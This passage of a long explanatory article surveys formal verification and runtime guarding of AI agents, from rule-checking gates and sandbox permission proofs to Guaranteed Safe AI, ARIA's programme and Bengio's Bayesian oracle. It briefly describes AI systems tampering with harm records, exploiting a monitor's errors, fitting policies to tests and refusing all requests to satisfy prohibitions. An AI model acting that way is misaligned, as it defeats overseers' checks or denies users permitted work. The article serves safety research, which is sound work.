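| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

When 34 tasks in which a user asks for something forbidden are included, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%. We would expect 100% from the theorem. The rise in completed tasks is more informative because the proof doesn't imply it. That rise is large for the open model Qwen3-32B and small for the two commercial models, which date from 2025. GPT-5, for instance, completed two or three more of the 50 airline tasks.

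Some of the company's rules require the user's explicit confirmation. In the tests, the agent records this confirmation by calling a tool that the researchers added. For those rules, the guarantee is only that the agent recorded a confirmation before acting, not that the user gave one.

### Proofs before the agent runs

Some developers fix the order of an agent's steps in a workflow graph. The model does the work at each step but can only move along the graph's edges. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks such graphs against rules before the agent runs. It pairs each step of the workflow with each state of the automaton that represents a rule, then searches every path through the pairs.

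Suppose a workflow sends large invoices to a person for approval before payment and sends small ones straight to payment. The search reaches "pay" in the state "no approval yet" along the small-invoice branch, so it reports that path as a violation. A monitor would detect the problem only when a small invoice arrived. The search takes little compute, because a workflow with 12 steps and a rule with three states give at most 36 pairs of step and state.

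Agentproof also checks the shape of the graph. In one email workflow, a developer had forgotten to connect the step that drafts a reply to the step that sends it, so ordinary emails were never answered. Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows that they had built, deliberately including faults. Five had structural faults of this kind, and ten failed a rule requiring a human approval step. Because the faults were planted, these figures don't show how common such faults are in practice. Xavier and colleagues also concede that some of the ten may not need a human. The basic version of the rule only checks whether the workflow contains a human step anywhere, while an optional version checks that every path to a sensitive tool passes through one.

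Many agents have no fixed workflow, so the model can call any tool at any time. The graph then has an edge directly from the model to "pay", and the check correctly fails. Such an agent needs a gate on its tool calls while it runs.

Another kind of proof concerns an agent's permissions. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes, closed environments with limited access to files and networks. According to NVIDIA, a supervisor outside the agent's environment checks outgoing requests and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. However, permission settings interact in ways that are hard to see. For example, the guide *Policy Prover* describes a read-only folder that another setting makes writable.

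OpenShell's prover looks for such mistakes with the SMT solver Z3. The developer zredlined (2026), who added it to the code, describes two questions that it answers: whether data can leave the sandbox, and whether the agent can write where it should only read. The second question has roughly this form:

is there a request r such that the settings allow r, and r writes to a service meant to be read-only?

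If the solver finds such a request, the engineer has a concrete mistake to fix. If none exists and the sandbox enforces the settings, no agent can make these writes. Permissions like these don't depend on what happened earlier in the run, so they can forbid payments altogether but can't express "no payment before approval".

Google has released a similar tool, also based on Z3, for policies written in its Common Expression Language. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives a newer reason for such proofs: AI agents now write policies themselves. An agent may fit its policy to the existing tests, and the policy may then fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

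### Forecasting a violation

An agent may need early warning that it is likely to break a rule such as "don't leave the house while the stove is on." *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) estimates how likely an agent is to break a rule later in the run. It describes each situation by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one situation followed another in past runs. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.

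For example, suppose the stove is on. At each step, the agent turns it off with probability 0.8, leaves the house with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays where it is. If the task ends once the stove is off, the probability that the agent eventually leaves with the stove on is:

0.1/(0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 11%

If the user requires a 90% chance of staying safe, the monitor intervenes by adding a warning to the model's prompt or by halting the agent. For a simulated household agent, warnings cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completions. The strictest halting version cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

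ProbGuard's theorem guarantees that, with enough past runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will heed a warning. The theorem also assumes that a Markov chain over the chosen facts describes the agent correctly. For example, if the facts include that the stove is on but not for how long, the chain gives the same risk after one minute as after an hour.

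The guarantee can require an enormous number of runs. In tests on a self-driving system, one factor in the formula for the sample size was above 10¹⁴. Wang and Wei used 30 runs per scenario, which they say is far too few for the guarantee. Even without the guarantee, the tests showed that the monitor gave useful warnings, up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a setting with no false alarms.

### Does the formula mean what the sentence means?

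All the rule-based proofs start from a formula, and a mistake in the formula makes the proof irrelevant without making it wrong. One of Agentproof's example policies, "deploy approval", is:

deploy → eventually approve

This requires approval after the deployment. To require approval before new software goes live, an organisation would need "earlier approve" instead. Agent-C's refund rule has a similar gap. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so on its own it doesn't check that the card belongs to the customer.

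Researchers wrote both formulas by hand. Language models can also translate rules into formal language, but they often get the meaning wrong. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and called specification the bottleneck of the field. Models' translations into a formal planning language usually have valid syntax, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of them had the right meaning.

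Results are better for safety rules than for planning problems. OpenAI's o1 wrote AgentSpec rules to detect household hazards. Of the cases these rules flagged, 95.6% were real hazards, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. The driving rules o1 wrote prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the τ-bench shop's policy into rules for Agent-C, and an agent using them did exactly as well as one using the hand-written rules. That is encouraging, but the test covered only one policy and one small agent model. A safety rule also describes only one restriction, whereas a planning problem describes a whole situation, so these figures don't measure how much newer models have improved.

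Xiao and colleagues use solvers to catch some mistakes by checking whether any behaviour could satisfy a rule and whether rules conflict. A rule can pass both checks and still be wrong. To help find such mistakes, an engineer can have a solver produce a trace that one candidate formula allows and another forbids. For the two versions of the deployment rule, "deploy, approve" is such a trace, and a manager who can't read temporal logic can still say whether it should be allowed.

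### Safe and completed tasks

An agent that refuses every request obeys every rule that only prohibits actions. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely, as the Agent-C table does. They report that in one τ-bench study, when 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely in most settings.

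Agent-C raised the rate on the same benchmark, so checking calls doesn't have to lead to low completion. In Kamath and colleagues' other comparisons, results varied widely between guardrails. Without a guardrail, Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% of the shop tasks safely. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, reduced this to 9.6% and still let the agent break rules in 23% of tasks. AgentSpec raised it to 37.4%, and Agent-C to 53.3%. On the airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec scored slightly higher than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but the agent broke rules in about a fifth of the tasks with AgentSpec.

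None of these figures is well established yet. Dantas and colleagues gave the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The 94% figure for unsafe actions comes from a single study that nobody has replicated. Most results for these systems come from their developers, and other teams may get different ones. AgentSpec achieved near-perfect results in its developers' tests, but when Kamath and colleagues tested it on ordinary tasks, agents using it complied in only 65% to 86% of cases. The difference may come from the rules each team wrote.

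Completing a task matters most where leaving it unfinished is dangerous. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, simulated agents that plan military supply and the evacuation of wounded people. A planner that ignored the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without a gate, but in none when a gate checked each call before it ran. After the gate refused a call, four in five runs still ended with a compliant result. In an evacuation, a run that did not could mean that the agent never sends a helicopter for a wounded person.

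## Could such guarantees extend to general-purpose AI?

A general-purpose AI might write software one minute and give medical advice the next, so no single rule about gaps, speeds or tool calls says what "safe" means for it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design for such systems with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
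- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

One proposed example is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The world model relates a molecule's structure to disease. The specification requires the AI to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or poisons, and to accept useful ones. For each sequence, the AI has to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. The AI in such a design can generally remain a black box, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification.

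The spacecraft docking proofs had the same three parts, but for general-purpose AI the world model may have to include human bodies, markets or a whole society. Dalrymple and colleagues think the effort is necessary because tests can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

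| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formulas for limited properties | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
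| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

At level 5 there is no world model, because the property holds in every possible world. For example, the output of a controller that ends in tanh stays between −1 and 1 whatever happens around it. The rules for tool calls in the previous section are specifications at level 3, and nobody knows how to write a specification at level 7.

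Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Their looser definition of "guaranteed safe" also accepts estimates that become correct only in the limit, but an operator can't tell from such an estimate how wrong it is today. A high level for one part also can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 world model shows only what happens in a simulator that nobody understands.

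### ARIA's programme

The British research agency ARIA is funding work on this proposal with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple, began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027.

The original plan had three parts: a common language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning, with £18 million in funding; and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. Another aim was to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

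ARIA dropped the machine-learning part in late 2025 and moved the £18 million into tools. It then cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Ammann, gives two reasons: general AI models had improved faster than expected, and international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. A call for proposals that closed in July 2026 invited teams to verify security-critical components or attack them.

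The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing products with companies. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. Neither Ammann's thesis nor ARIA's programme page describes a finished AI system with a guarantee. The programme has another year to run, but it now concentrates on guarantees for what AI produces, such as code, and much less on a gatekeeper around a powerful AI.

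### A cautious view of many theories

Several theories about the world usually fit the same data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory is true. They assume that one of the theories under consideration is correct. Following the majority of theories could mean rejecting the correct one. The true probability of harm, however, can't exceed the highest estimate from any of the theories. Relying on that estimate could let a single implausible theory block every action, so the method should ignore theories that the data have made implausible.

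In the mathematical version, each theory τ gets a weight P(τ) before any data arrive. After the data D, its weight is proportional to:

P(τ) · P(D | τ)

The second factor is the probability that the theory gave to the data. Now rank the theories by weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let τ* be the true theory. If α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action:

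true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

The proof uses a supermartingale, as do the certificates for random environments. Because the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never rises. This quantity starts at 1/P(τ*), so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δ · P(τ*)) is at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory's weight stays above δ · P(τ*), and therefore above α. Since the weights of all theories sum to 1, the true theory then always passes the test, so the highest estimate among the theories kept is at least the true one.

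Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant wants to open a valve. It has three theories of the plant, which had equal weights at the start:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability that opening the valve causes a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The weighted average risk is 1.7%. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 1.67%. Theory C has 2% of the weight, so it stays, and the bound is 60%. If more data reduce C's weight to 1%, C drops out and the bound falls to B's 5%. Raising α to 3% would drop C now, but the guarantee would then hold with a probability of just under 91%.

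The 95% guarantee covers the entire run, which is better than a 5% chance of error at each decision, but the risks of the actions themselves still add up.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data, in which the AI uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and harm. With enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent's data aren't independent, because its actions affect what it sees.

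The most demanding assumption is that the true theory is among the candidates and that the designer can put a lower bound on its starting weight. A general-purpose AI would need an enormous number of candidates. With a million theories of equal starting weight, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 5 in 100 million. Theories with almost no support would then stay in the set, and any one of them could block an action.

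The experiment shows this problem on a small scale. An agent chose among ten arms of a simulated gambling machine that exploded if a single reward was too high. The rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no settings, which gives 1,024 theories, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to one, the agent often caused explosions. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem therefore does not support the values of α that worked reasonably well.

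An AI might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both stay in the set. If the "harm happened" theory counts tampering as harm, the safeguard can block the first attempt to tamper.

The wider project, which Bengio calls "Scientist AI", aims to build a model that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own, and to let it judge actions that other AIs propose. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. The theorem assumes exact weights, but calculating them is infeasible for large sets of theories, so such a model would have to estimate them with a neural network. The open problems that Bengio and colleagues list include how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an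 agent from learning to exploit those errors.

### Objections and replies

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harm. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A designer can substitute a measurable criterion, but an AI that optimises strongly for it may satisfy it and still cause harm.

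They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. This is true, but a mistake in the statement is more serious here, because people may relax other precautions once they have a proof. A better reply is that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, "the car doesn't hit anyone" is fairly precise, even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Bengio and colleagues avoid the formal statement altogether by treating different readings of "harm" as different theories. They still need data that carry information about harm, and leave collecting it to future work.

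World models are also incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, but small errors still add up over a long run, as they do with learned world models. That is one reason for their suggestion to approve an AI for a limited time and then verify it again.

They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI could carry out complicated plans against us only in a predictable world. It doesn't follow that people could obtain such a model. An attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might choose and that people can audit. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible reactions and proving safety for all of them, much as set-based prediction does for road users. Traffic rules and the limits of braking keep road users' sets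 small, but nothing comparable limits how a person might react to a chatbot's advice.

A proof about a model applies to the real world only if the model accurately captures everything relevant. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs down to the hardware, watch for signs that the world model is wrong, and keep a backup system ready.

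These objections apply most strongly to the ambitious guarantees. Proving that a DNA synthesiser never makes any sequence on a fixed list requires hardly any biology in the world model, though the synthesiser would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Proofs about models can also be reliable in practice. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

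### When proofs become cheap

Another serious objection in 2024 was the amount of work needed to write proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. For ordinary software, this has largely happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

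The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. Anthropic restated the outcomes that the tests expect as properties of the compiled programs, and Claude wrote the proofs. For 239 entry points, the property is roughly:

for every input under 64 MB: the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and that Claude also repaired bugs it found along the way. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

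The proofs are 180 million lines long according to Smith (2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) and a billion according to Keles (2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). Nobody will read that many lines, and nobody has to. A language model's mistakes do little damage here, because a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). The same applies to mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days.

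Proofs that take little work to produce help most with the ordinary software around a learned model. An engineer could now try to prove that a gate's code blocks every call its rule forbids, or that a neural network verifier is sound, which competitions can test but not prove. AI may also be good at finding certificates for controllers, since these are hard to find but much easier to check.

Proofs about the networks themselves are harder. A programmer who checks the length of a list before reading from it has put a reason for safety into the code, and a proof can follow that reason. Training doesn't leave such reasons in any known place. Deciding whether a ReLU network has no counterexample to a given property is also co-NP-complete, so unless NP equals co-NP, which most theorists doubt, some true properties of networks have no short proof. If the property is false, no proof exists, and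 the network has to be fixed. Claude could repair a faulty library by changing its code, but an engineer usually has to retrain a faulty network, with no certainty that this removes the fault.

Someone must also still supply the specification and the world model. For the libraries, the fuzz tests supplied the specification, and everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash. The processor and the operating system are human designs with detailed documentation. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but Ammann, who funds such work, also expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions.

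A general-purpose AI has no such guarantee itself, but it can already write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. The user can check the proof and run the program without the AI, and so doesn't have to trust the AI's intentions. The specification does have to cover everything that matters, because a program proved never to crash could still secretly send the user's files to a stranger.
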